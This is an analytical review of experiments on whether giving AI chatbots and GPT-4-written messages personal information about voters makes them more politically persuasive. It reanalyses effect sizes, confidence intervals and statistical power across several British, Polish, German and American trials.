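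In a personalised conversation, the model starts with information about the person. Most experiments measure only what this information adds to what the person reveals while talking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing a voter's main objection makes a model 2 percentage points more persuasive, and that three in four voters mention their objection early on. A profile that revealed the objection would add 2 points to a written message but only 0.5 points, on average, to a conversation. Adapting to the person could matter a great deal even if a trial found no advantage for the profile, because the chatbots in both groups adapt to what people tell them.

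### Three ways of using advance information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is by far the largest test. It reports three experiments from December 2024 to May 2025, in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the strongest available at the time.

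Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a position on the issue and explained their view in their own words. Software then decided at random whether to use their personal information. The researchers tried three methods:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's rating and explanation to the chatbot's prompt.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal information. This covered the rating, the explanation and nine other facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
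- In the second and third, they used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one, either with or without the participant's information.

Personal information made conversations 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average across all methods and experiments (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

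The interval excludes zero, so this is the clearest evidence so far that information about a person helps a language model change that person's attitude. Only a very large study could have found so small a gain. The average conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 pp, so the personal information accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

The reward model is the most interesting of the three methods because, like the software in Tappin and colleagues' video experiment, it had data on what had persuaded people. The data came from 56,283 conversations, but personal information improved its choices by less than 1 percentage point.

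The drafts for each turn may have offered little to choose from, though. They all came from the same model with the same prompt, so they were presumably similar, and similar replies will tend to work best on the same people. The training conversations were also spread over 707 issues, with about 80 per issue, which is not many for learning which argument suits which person.

The prompt-only method did not include demographic facts, so the study has no exact equivalent of the simplest approach for a campaign, which is to paste a voter's record into an ordinary chatbot's prompt.

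#### Other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

Most of the other changes that the researchers tested had larger effects.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | +0.26 pp (P = 0.230) |
| Using personal information | +0.43 pp |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | +1.59 pp |
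| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.29 pp |
| Adding a reward model to open models | +2.32 pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a written message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 pp |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a written message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 pp |

The paper concludes that personalisation matters less than model scale, post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) and prompting. This is true when comparing the largest gains in each category, but not for every method. Personal information helped about as much as fine-tuning on successful conversations, and nearly as much as using a reward model with commercial models.

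A campaign can tell a chatbot to use facts and also give it a profile. But the instruction to use facts costs nothing and gained about five times as much as the profile. A campaign that has to buy or collect personal data would need to decide whether an extra 0.43 percentage points is worth the money.

Two of the prompts also involved tailoring. One told the model to connect its case to its audience's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the person's views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This suggests that a lack of attention to the individual was not what limited the basic chatbot's persuasiveness. Appealing to values or listening could still be useful, because a model may follow such instructions badly or spend too many turns asking questions.

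#### The published version

The study appeared in the journal Science on 4 December 2025, according to *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025). The July preprint reports 76,977 participants, but an online summary of the Science article, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357. The larger figure may count some people more than once, since participants could have more than one conversation. The numbers of models and issues are the same in both, and the summary also reports a far smaller effect from personalisation than from post-training or prompting.

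### A chatbot that may not adapt

To measure the overall value of adapting to each person, researchers have to stop the comparison chatbot from adapting. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on real elections and a ballot measure, but only the Polish one included this comparison. The Canadian experiment varied only whether the chatbot could use facts, so all of the paper's evidence on personalisation comes from Poland.

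In Poland, 2,118 participants talked to a model that promoted either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, who later met in the run-off of the 2025 presidential election. In the baseline version, the model received information on whom the participant intended to vote for, how strongly they leaned towards either candidate, how likely they were to vote, which issue they cared about most and what they had written about it.

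The non-personalised version had none of this. Its prompt also included an instruction not to adapt to the person's concerns, questions or reactions. The model could briefly acknowledge each reply but then had to return to arguments for a general audience, which is about as close as a conversation can come to a generic message.

After baseline conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Nawrocki chatbot favoured Nawrocki by 9.94 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to the pro-Trzaskowski one. Without personalisation, the gap was 1.58 points smaller (P = 0.487; confidence interval from 6.05 points smaller to 2.88 points larger).

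That gap of 1.58 points combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. Personalisation therefore added about half of it, or 0.8 pp, to each chatbot's effect, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.0 pp. The 0.43 pp from the British experiments is well within that interval.

The interval also includes a much larger advantage for personalisation. At one end, the chatbots lose about 60 per cent of their effect when they stop adapting, and at the other they become almost 30 per cent more persuasive. Each version of the prompt had only about 530 participants, split between two candidates, so the experiment was too small to show that personalisation made no difference, although the result is often summarised that way. It was large enough to detect the effect of making the chatbot avoid facts, which reduced the gap by 7.74 points.

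#### Signs of an effect in Poland

Some other Polish results appear to favour personalisation. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the baseline chatbot for Trzaskowski raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the rival chatbot. Removing personalisation eliminated that effect, reducing it by 5.2 points (P = 0.016).

But the effect also fell, by 6.0 points, in another version of the experiment, which kept the profile and removed most of the advice on how to persuade. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the equivalent effect rose with both changes, by 4.5 and 5.8 points. The simplest explanation is that the baseline groups happened to come out low among Nawrocki's supporters and high in the other camp, which would make any alternative look better in the first and worse in the second.

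Personalisation also seemed to help with some voters and hurt with others. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that, among people who leaned towards Nawrocki by one standard deviation more than average, the gap between the two chatbots was about 12 points with personalisation and 6 without. Among people who leaned equally far the other way, it was about 8 points with personalisation and 11 without. If this difference is real, a campaign should personalise only for voters who lean towards Nawrocki. However, the difference is barely significant (P = 0.046), and the researchers made the same comparison for two other versions of the prompt.

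An online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes an analysis of the transcripts in which personalisation and evidence were the two strongest predictors of persuasion. This is consistent with the experiment, because a chatbot can personalise more when someone writes long, open replies, and people who write such replies may be easier to persuade anyway. Random assignment removes that problem, so the experimental estimate deserves more weight.

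The published transcripts also show that a model can use a profile clumsily. In one conversation, translated from Polish, the chatbot tells a participant that their "89/100 chance of voting" shows how well they understand the importance of the election. Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's details, but the prompts for these conversations didn't include that instruction.

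### The 81 per cent figure

The best-known result in favour of personalised conversation comes from structured debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans to debate one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and was given either no information about the person or six facts: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each of the four combinations had 150 debates.

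The debates lasted about ten minutes and had three stages: an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. The software randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, whatever their own view. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Salvi and colleagues report the results as odds, meaning the chance that someone ends up above a given level of agreement with their opponent divided by the chance that they don't. The reference group is people who debated a human who had no profile of them. The table's last column converts the odds into shares by assuming, purely for illustration, that 40 per cent of that group ended up above the chosen level.

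| Opponent | Change in odds (95% confidence interval) | Share above the chosen level |
|---|---|---|
| Human without a profile | Reference | 40% |
| Human with a profile | −15.7% (−42.2 to +23.0) | 36% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% (−16.2 to +77.3) | 45% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7) | 55% |

The widely quoted 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 given a profile with a human given none, so it combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the profile. It also includes any disadvantage the human opponents had from typing under time pressure and sometimes defending a position they did not hold.

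The advantage of tailoring is the ratio of the last two rows. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent. Salvi and colleagues don't give this figure in the main text, but they report a P value of 0.04 for the comparison, which implies a confidence interval from about +2 to +117 per cent. The profile probably helped, but the data are compatible with almost no benefit and with a very large one. The paper's claim that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without a profile is therefore too strong.

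The result is also often reported as personalised GPT-4 being more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. This figure is the 81.2 per cent rise in odds converted to a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644), and it leaves out pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. The equivalent figure against GPT-4 without a profile is about 60 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), had 820 participants and reported an 81.7 per cent rise in odds, also compared with human opponents.

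Later researchers have sometimes used the figure as if it measured personalisation alone. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, correctly describe it in their introduction as a comparison with humans. But in planning their sample, they treat 81.2 per cent as the increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalisation. An 81 per cent increase would raise a probability of 40 per cent to 72 per cent if applied to the probability, but to 55 per cent if applied to the odds.

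Dalmiere and colleagues converted the figure to a standardised effect of 0.33 and calculated that they needed 731 participants. Converted the same way, the 49 per cent advantage over GPT-4 without a profile is an effect of 0.22, which would require more than twice as many participants. Neither effect suited their study very well, because all the models they compared had the participants' profiles.

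#### Why the debates gave a larger estimate

Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis, in which personalised GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further than a human did, or 9 pp of the full scale. About two thirds of the rise in odds, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the profile, which would put the advantage of tailoring at very roughly 6 pp. The British experiments found an advantage of 0.43 pp.

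Part of the difference is probably due to chance. With 150 debates in each group, only a large observed advantage could be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to be an overestimate. The lower end of the confidence interval, converted in the same rough way, is about 0.3 percentage points, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The format of the conversations may explain some of the remaining difference. In the British experiments, people discussed their own opinions, so the chatbot could learn what mattered to them as they talked. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued for an assigned side, so their statements were a poor guide to what they believed, and a profile could add more.

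Arguing for a side also seems to have changed participants' views. With every kind of opponent except personalised GPT-4, they moved on average towards the position they had been defending. Much of the profile's apparent benefit may therefore have come from counteracting the effect of participants' own arguments. That benefit may not carry over to campaign messages, whose readers haven't just spent ten minutes arguing the opposite case.

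It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the profiles. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference between debates with and without a profile in features of its writing such as length, tone and analytical language. They suggest that GPT-4 may have raised different issues. That is plausible, since tailoring depends more on the choice of argument than on style, but they did not test it.

On the ten propositions about which people had the strongest opinions, the rise in odds for personalised GPT-4 over humans was 64.2 per cent and no longer significant (P = 0.14). The interval, from −14.7 to +216.1 per cent, is too wide to tell whether personalisation works less well on such subjects, which campaigns usually fight over.

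### Information that a conversation doesn't bring out

Advance information should be most useful when people would not mention it themselves. *Sensed but Not Told* tested an extreme case, in which GPT-4 Turbo received data on heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset while arguing against the wearer's opinion. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations, two with the data and two without. Before the researchers revealed what the headset was doing, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all the conversations, their attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data, or about 9.5 pp of the full scale.

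With 24 people, that figure is very uncertain (the interval runs from about 1 to 18 pp). The prompts also differed, since only the chatbot with sensor readings was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The experiment justifies a larger one, but it is not yet evidence that bodily signals make a chatbot much more persuasive.

A more ordinary source of personal information is the chatbot's own memory. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that services such as ChatGPT and Claude store information about their users and draw on it in later answers. The chatbot may therefore begin a political conversation with far more information about the user than a voter file contains. Campaigns do not normally have access to this information, which is held by the company that runs the chatbot.

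### From conversations to written messages

The British estimate of 0.43 pp comes only from conversations, although the same study also included written messages. The figure for written messages could be higher or lower. A model writing a message has no replies to draw on, so a profile should add more. On the other hand, the participants' information included an explanation of their opinion in their own words, which is better material than most campaigns have. A chatbot also has several turns to use this information, whereas a 200-word message may have room for only one or two arguments.

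The written trials suggest that the first of these reasons does not produce a large advantage. Hackenburg and Margetts used the same family of models and a similar kind of profile as Salvi and colleagues, with far more participants, and found that tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones. An advantage of 6 pp would have been obvious in that trial, but one of 0.43 pp might not have been, so their result is compatible with the British one.

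Conversations with chatbots beat written messages by about 3 pp. This may be because chatbots adapt to people, in which case better profiles could bring some of the gain to written messages. But a nine-minute conversation also contains many more arguments than a short text. In the Polish experiment, adaptation of every kind added about 0.8 pp, although the interval extends to 3 pp, so adaptation could account for the whole difference. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for their interactive conversations over a generic message, so the 3 pp difference may depend on the model and the design.

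Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment gives a further reason not to apply the debate results to written text. They had GPT-4 write personalised texts on ten propositions, chosen because opinions on them had changed most in Salvi and colleagues' debates. The texts changed readers' opinions no more than a neutral text did (a standardised difference of −0.01). The experiment did not include a generic message from GPT-4, so the advantage of tailoring is unknown. But for that advantage to be near 6 pp, a generic message would have had to push readers away from the position it defended.

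## What size of advantage the trials could detect

Hackenburg and Margetts describe GPT-4's tailored and generic messages as not statistically different, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced a gap as large as the one they found. This doesn't show that the two kinds of message were equally persuasive, because a small trial can miss a real difference. A trial with ten participants, for example, would almost never find a significant one.

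In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read a personalised letter from a future child, a letter from a generic future person, or a factual report. Neither letter significantly raised support for climate policies or willingness to donate, compared with the report. But the two letters could still have differed from each other in their effects, and the report may itself have persuaded people.

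### From a P value to an interval

A confidence interval is more useful here because it gives the range of advantages that fit the data. For the GPT-4 trial, it can be calculated from the published difference of −1.37 percentage points and P value of 0.226. That P value means the estimate was 1.21 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 1.37 ÷ 1.21 = 1.13 points. The 95% interval is −1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13, or about −3.6 to +0.8 points.

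Tappin and colleagues' matched videos were 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single video. A 70 per cent gain over GPT-4's generic messages would be 4.3 percentage points, which is far outside the interval. The interval includes both an advantage of half a point and a loss of 3 points.

An equivalence test checks whether two messages are close enough to count as equal. The researcher first chooses a margin, say 1 pp either way, and then tests whether the data rule out every larger difference. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means checking whether the 90% interval lies wholly within the margin. For the GPT-4 trial that interval runs from −3.2 to +0.5 pp, so the trial doesn't establish equivalence, because tailored messages could have done worse than generic ones by more than 1 pp. The trial does give fairly good evidence that tailoring didn't gain 1 pp or more.

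In the British chatbot experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tailored messages had an estimated advantage of 0.43 percentage points (pp) over generic ones, with a 90% interval of about 0.25 to 0.61 pp. The advantage is clearly above zero, but because the whole interval is below 1 pp, it is also practically equivalent to zero by the 1 pp standard.

### Why disagreement between issues matters

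Hackenburg and Margetts' pooled P value looked too high, possibly because they treated two effects measured against the same control group as independent. The other two pooled P values support that explanation. The three P values imply standard errors of 1.13, 1.19 and 1.28 percentage points. Treating the effects as independent, and assuming that attitudes have a standard deviation of just under 20 points, gives almost the same standard errors (1.12, 1.19 and 1.28).

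Comparing the messages directly narrows the interval, but only for the average of these four issues. The advantage of tailoring ranged from +1.65 pp on privacy to −4.65 pp on China. Estimating the advantage for political issues in general means treating these four as a sample from a larger set. The mean advantage is −1.6 pp and the standard deviation across issues is 2.7 pp, so the standard error is 2.7 ÷ √4, or about 1.4 pp. With only four issues, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, instead of 1.96.

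| What the interval describes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The published pooled comparison | −1.4 pp | −3.6 to +0.8 |
| These four issues, comparing messages directly | −1.3 pp | −2.5 to just below 0 |
| Issues of this kind in general | −1.6 pp | −5.9 to +2.7 |

The last interval is the appropriate one for a campaign about a fifth issue, but even it understates the uncertainty, because the researchers chose the issues rather than drawing them at random.

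Recruiting more readers would hardly narrow the uncertainty, because the true advantage seems to vary between issues, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points after subtracting sampling noise. With that much variation, a trial would need roughly 225 issues to detect an average advantage of 0.43 percentage points, however many people read about each one. This is only a rough guide, because four issues are too few to estimate the variation well. But it shows the value of using many issues, as the British design did, with ten in its first round of conversations and 697 in the later rounds.

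### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power. The smallest effect for which a trial has that much power is its minimum detectable effect.

Suppose two groups each have n people, and attitudes within a group have standard deviation σ. The standard error of the difference between the groups is σ√(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80 per cent of them to pass that line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives:

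n per group = 15.7 × σ² ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many people. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 pp for attitudes measured once and 15 pp for attitudes adjusted for an earlier measurement.

| True advantage | People per group, σ = 25 pp | People per group, σ = 15 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pp | 613 | 221 |
| 2 pp | 2,453 | 883 |
| 1 pp | 9,813 | 3,533 |
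| 0.43 pp | about 53,000 | about 19,000 |

Both assumptions are close to what the trials imply. The German trial's P values suggest a standard deviation of about 24 pp. The GPT-4 trial's figure is lower, at about 20 pp, partly because the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge. For the British experiments, the published interval implies about 16 pp if half of the roughly 91,000 conversations used personal information.

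Asking about attitudes beforehand reduces the number of participants a trial needs, because people's earlier answers predict their later ones. Adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two answers. A correlation of 0.8 cuts a standard deviation of 25 pp to 15 pp and the required sample by 64 per cent. Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes only after the messages. With their group sizes and a standard deviation of 20 pp, a direct comparison could detect an advantage as small as about 1.7 pp. If the true advantage was 0.43 pp, that comparison had about an 11 per cent chance of producing a significant result.

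#### The German trial

Behl and Zarbock split 271 participants into three groups of about 90. With a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (pp), the minimum detectable effect on a single topic is 10.4 pp. Averaging each person's answers over four topics would reduce that to 5.2 pp if the answers were uncorrelated, or to 6.6 pp if their correlation were 0.2. The trial was too small to reliably detect an advantage of 1 or 2 pp.

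Tailored messages scored lower than generic ones in Behl and Zarbock's trial. They argue that sample size alone can't explain why they found no advantage, because the effect would have to reverse, but chance can easily reverse a small effect in a small sample. Their P values imply a standard error of about 1.9 pp. If tailoring truly added 1 pp, tailored messages would still score lower in about 30 per cent of trials like theirs, and about 5 per cent would show a deficit as large as the one they observed. Their result is therefore some evidence against an advantage of 1 pp, and very little against one of 0.43 pp.

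#### The American trials with counter-attitudinal messages

Argyle and colleagues write that their design could detect differences of 2 pp or more, and that a later analysis put the limit at about 1.5 pp. In each experiment, slightly more than 300 people read each kind of written message. With groups of that size, the formula gives 2 pp only if people's changes in attitude had a standard deviation of 9 pp or less, and 1.5 pp only if it was below 7 pp. (If the lower figure refers to both experiments combined, 9.5 pp would be enough.)

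Such small deviations are possible because the same people answered the same three questions a few minutes apart, and many probably gave nearly identical answers. But the published results confirm this only loosely, since the standard deviation just had to be below about 18 pp for an effect of 2.5 pp to be significant against the control group. At 18 pp, the trial could detect only differences of about 4 pp or more.

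If the trial could detect an advantage of 2 percentage points, as claimed, the 95% interval for the advantage of tailoring extends about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. Argyle and colleagues say they had enough power to detect the effects that theories of customisation usually predict, and that any remaining advantage would have to be smaller than researchers expect. Their reading is fair, but it concerns the theories, and a campaign may still care about an advantage too small to interest a theorist.

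### Smaller groups and results near the end of the scale

Researchers who find no advantage overall often look for one in subgroups, but this is unpromising because an advantage must be larger to be detected reliably in a smaller sample. Among readers with liberal views on education, for example, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only an advantage of about 4.8 pp or more, even with a standard deviation of 9 pp. The lack of significant differences in their subgroups is therefore weak evidence that tailoring worked equally well in each.

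Showing that tailoring works better for one group than for another is harder still. If each group is half the sample, the difference in advantage between them has twice the standard error of the overall advantage. Assuming σ = 25 pp, detecting a 0.43 pp difference between Democrats and Republicans would take about 212,000 people per kind of message.

When most people give similar answers near the top of the attitude scale, as they did on renewable energy in the GPT-4 trial, the standard error shrinks and a precision-weighted mean gives that issue more weight. Judging by the published P values, renewable energy carried about a third of the weight in the direct comparison, more than any other issue. Leaving it out moves the estimate from −1.3 to −1.6 pp. In the German trial, average agreement on the motorway speed limit was below 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. Some readers may have softened their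 views slightly but still chosen the lowest answer, in which case the change would not show in the results.

### Why small positive studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the positive results. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 with a profile had an advantage of roughly 6 percentage points over GPT-4 without one (P = 0.04). That implies a standard error of about 2.9 points, so no estimate below about 5.7 points could have been significant at the 5% level.

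If the true advantage in those debates was 0.43 pp, only about one such trial in 20 would find a significant difference, and each significant estimate would be at least 13 times too large. A third of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign, favouring GPT-4 without the profile. The true advantage in the debates may well be larger than 0.43 pp, since they differed from the British conversations in several ways, but the estimate of 6 pp is a poor guide to how much larger it is.

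A significant result in one study and a non-significant one in the next can also come from the same true effect. Caffier and colleagues found a gain from tailored charity appeals in their second study but not in their first, and they attribute it to writers who were more like their readers. They may be right, but the gain had a P value of 0.010. If the true gain equalled the observed one, an identical study would still miss significance about 27 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore test the difference between two studies' results before trying to explain it.

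Exaggeration gets worse if journals prefer significant results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) checked for this publication bias in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. Egger's test showed a systematic difference between the results of small and large studies (P = 0.018), but the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing from a lopsided set of results, indicated that none were missing. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low.

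With 12 estimates from seven studies, neither check is very sensitive. The meta-analysis compared language models with humans, and only one of its estimates involved personalisation, so it can't show whether small trials of tailoring with null results have gone unpublished. Several null results were published, two of them in PNAS, and their preregistered plans make selective reporting less likely. If any trials are missing, they are probably small ones.

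### The main trials side by side

The table covers trials that compared political messages or conversations that used information about the reader with ones that did not. The sample sizes include only the people in that comparison, except in two rows. The row for Hackenburg and colleagues gives the sample size for the whole trial, and the British row gives the number of conversations. Several intervals are approximate because they were calculated from published P values.

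| Trial | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Advantage of tailoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | about 6,900 | Demographic and political profile or none, written | Attitude afterwards | −1.4 pp | −3.6 to +0.8 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 4,955 in the whole trial | Voice of the reader's party or generic, written | Attitude afterwards | 0.0 pp | −1.5 to +1.5 |
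| Argyle and colleagues | 635 and 619 | Full profile or none, written | Attitude before and after | No clear difference | About ±1.4 around the estimate, if the claimed power is right |
| Behl and Zarbock | about 180 | Political values or none, written | Attitude afterwards | −2.1 pp | −5.8 to +1.5 |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | about 91,000 conversations | Personal information or none, conversation | Attitude before and after | +0.43 pp | +0.22 to +0.64 |
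| Lin and colleagues, Poland | about 1,060 | Profile and adaptation or neither, conversation | Candidate preference before and after | +0.8 pp | −1.4 to +3.0 |
| Salvi and colleagues | 300 | Demographic profile or none, debate | Attitude before and after | +49% in odds | +2% to +117% |

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is not included here because its studies had no generic message, although its abstract describes tailored advertisements as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones.

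### Whether the results conflict

The null results and the British result are compatible. For every null trial in the table with a published interval, the interval includes an advantage of 0.43 pp, and none of those trials had much chance of detecting it. Argyle and colleagues say they might miss differences of 1 to 1.5 pp.

The average of the three written trials with numerical estimates, weighted by precision, is an advantage of about −0.6 percentage points for tailored over generic messages, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.6. The interval includes a gain of 0.43 points, but not one much larger. It would be wider if it allowed for disagreement between issues.

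The two studies' results conflict in one comparison. When GPT-4's tailored and generic messages are compared directly, the interval for those four issues ends just below zero and no longer includes 0.43 pp. The simplest explanation is that the studies measured different things. One averaged over four issues and used written messages, while the other averaged over hundreds and used conversations in which the chatbot often knew the person's own explanation of their view. Tailoring can do slightly worse than a generic message in the first setting and slightly better in the second.

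A bias of a few tenths of a point would also matter for the British estimate, though it would be too small to detect in the other trials. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers filled in the missing answers with participants' earlier attitudes and got substantively the same results, so dropout is unlikely to explain the advantage.

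### When 0.43 points would matter

In a hypothetical election with a million voters, a campaign persuades 200,000 of them to talk to a chatbot. The average British conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 pp, which suggests an effect of about 9.2 pp without personal information. If each point of attitude change becomes a point of vote share among those 200,000 people, the chatbot wins 18,400 votes without personal information. Using personal information adds 0.43 pp, or 860 votes. If all 860 would otherwise have gone to the main opponent, the campaign's lead grows by 1,720 votes, or 0.17 pp.

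On these assumptions, profiles decide the election only if the margin would otherwise have been smaller than that. And the assumptions are generous:

- Everyone counted has a conversation of about nine minutes.
- A change of opinion on an issue becomes an equal change in votes. If only a tenth of it does, profiles add 86 votes.
- The effect lasts until election day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the part due to profiles faded equally fast, about 340 of the 860 votes would be left.
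- The opponent doesn't do the same thing.

A campaign could instead win 860 votes without profiles by holding conversations with about 9,300 more people, an increase of just under 5 per cent. If more people are available at the same cost, profiles are worth buying only if each costs less than about 5 per cent of what the campaign spends to get a person into a conversation. A party that already holds the data might easily stay below that limit, but one that has to survey voters first probably wouldn't.

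The choice of message can also matter more than tailoring. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted data from an experiment on personalised advertisements and found that the advertisements differed from one another far more than personalised versions differed from non-personalised ones. The British chatbots gained 2.29 percentage points from an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which would be worth about 4,600 votes in the invented election.

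## Why accurate profiles added so little

Party and religion predict many of a voter's opinions, yet giving them to a language model helped surprisingly little. The model may have written much the same message with the profile as without it, or it may have changed the message but misjudged what would convince the reader. The same arguments may work best on nearly everyone, which would leave little to gain from tailoring. Or tailoring may have improved the message in one way and damaged it in another. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the mix could differ between issues.

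### Whether the messages were really tailored

Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants what kind of person would find the message they had read most compelling, from someone very different from themselves to someone very similar in political and demographic attributes. Readers of accurately tailored messages chose "somewhat similar" more often than readers of generic messages (by 4.3 percentage points, P = 0.001) and readers of falsely tailored messages (by 4.4 points, P = 0.009). Readers of falsely tailored messages chose "very different" more often than readers of accurately tailored ones (by 2.8 points, P = 0.001).

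GPT-4 did use the profiles, but few readers could tell. If tailoring worked only on the extra 4.3 per cent who noticed the fit, each of them would have to move about 23 points further to raise the average by 1 point. But a message can suit its reader without the reader noticing, and the researchers had told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring, so this check may understate how much the texts differed.

Argyle and colleagues compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers (1,024 per text here) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the researchers plotted these in two dimensions, the generic and tailored messages formed separate but neighbouring clusters. They then had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, and plotted those summaries the same way. The summaries of generic and tailored messages overlapped, and only the liberal and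 conservative arguments remained apart.

Argyle and colleagues took this as a sign that their experiment had worked, because the groups differed in how GPT-4 presented its case and not in the quality of its arguments. It is less encouraging for tailoring, because changing the presentation won't help much if different readers need different arguments.

But the plots compare groups of messages, not individual readers. Suppose GPT-4 had five arguments for more immigration and used each equally often in the tailored and generic messages. The clusters would overlap completely even if every reader of a tailored message had received the right argument. A more informative test would check whether the arguments given to two people with different profiles differ more than those given to two readers of generic messages. One-sentence summaries also leave out examples and evidence, which a model could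 tailor too.

The GPT-4 trial's results are harder to square with the idea that the messages barely differed. Nearly identical texts should have nearly identical effects. But generic messages clearly beat tailored ones on China, and messages tailored to an accurate profile clearly beat those tailored to a wrong one on NATO, so GPT-4 must have changed something that mattered to readers.

A trial could settle this by randomly varying how strongly the prompt asks the model to adapt to the reader. If the messages in earlier trials were too similar, stronger tailoring should increase their advantage over generic messages. If stronger tailoring makes the messages less persuasive, the model was already adapting enough but doing it badly.

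### How well models know the reader

In 2023, Santurkar and others compared the answers of nine language models with the opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's summary, none of the models represented the groups accurately, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped very little.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two ways this could have weakened GPT-4's messages. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what a group believes, or it may have known the group's most common view and written as if every member held it. The researchers link the second problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and may push it towards one typical answer per group.

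Newer models are better at predicting the opinions of whole groups. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports how closely models' predictions match real survey answers. Claude 3.5 scored about 92 for every age group, while OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, scored between 62 and 69.

Individuals are harder to predict. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models predict how more than 17,000 Americans had answered 30 policy questions. The best models were right about 72 per cent of the time. Judging by the published error rates, always guessing the majority's answer would have been right about 57 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini (70.5 per cent) was hardly better than the much older GPT-3.5 (69.9 per cent). However, the study mostly used small or cheap models, so it may miss progress among the strongest ones.

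The models relied heavily on party and nearly always exaggerated the distance between Democrats and Republicans. GPT-3.5's median error in estimating support for a policy was 11 percentage points among Democrats and 29 among Republicans. The main difficulty seems to have been with Republicans in general. Shor and colleagues warn that models do especially badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but GPT-3.5's median error for that group was 27 points, about the same as for white Republicans.

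The order of the facts in a profile also mattered. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. The highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question. A model this sensitive to order could presumably also write a different message for the same voter if the campaign listed age before party.

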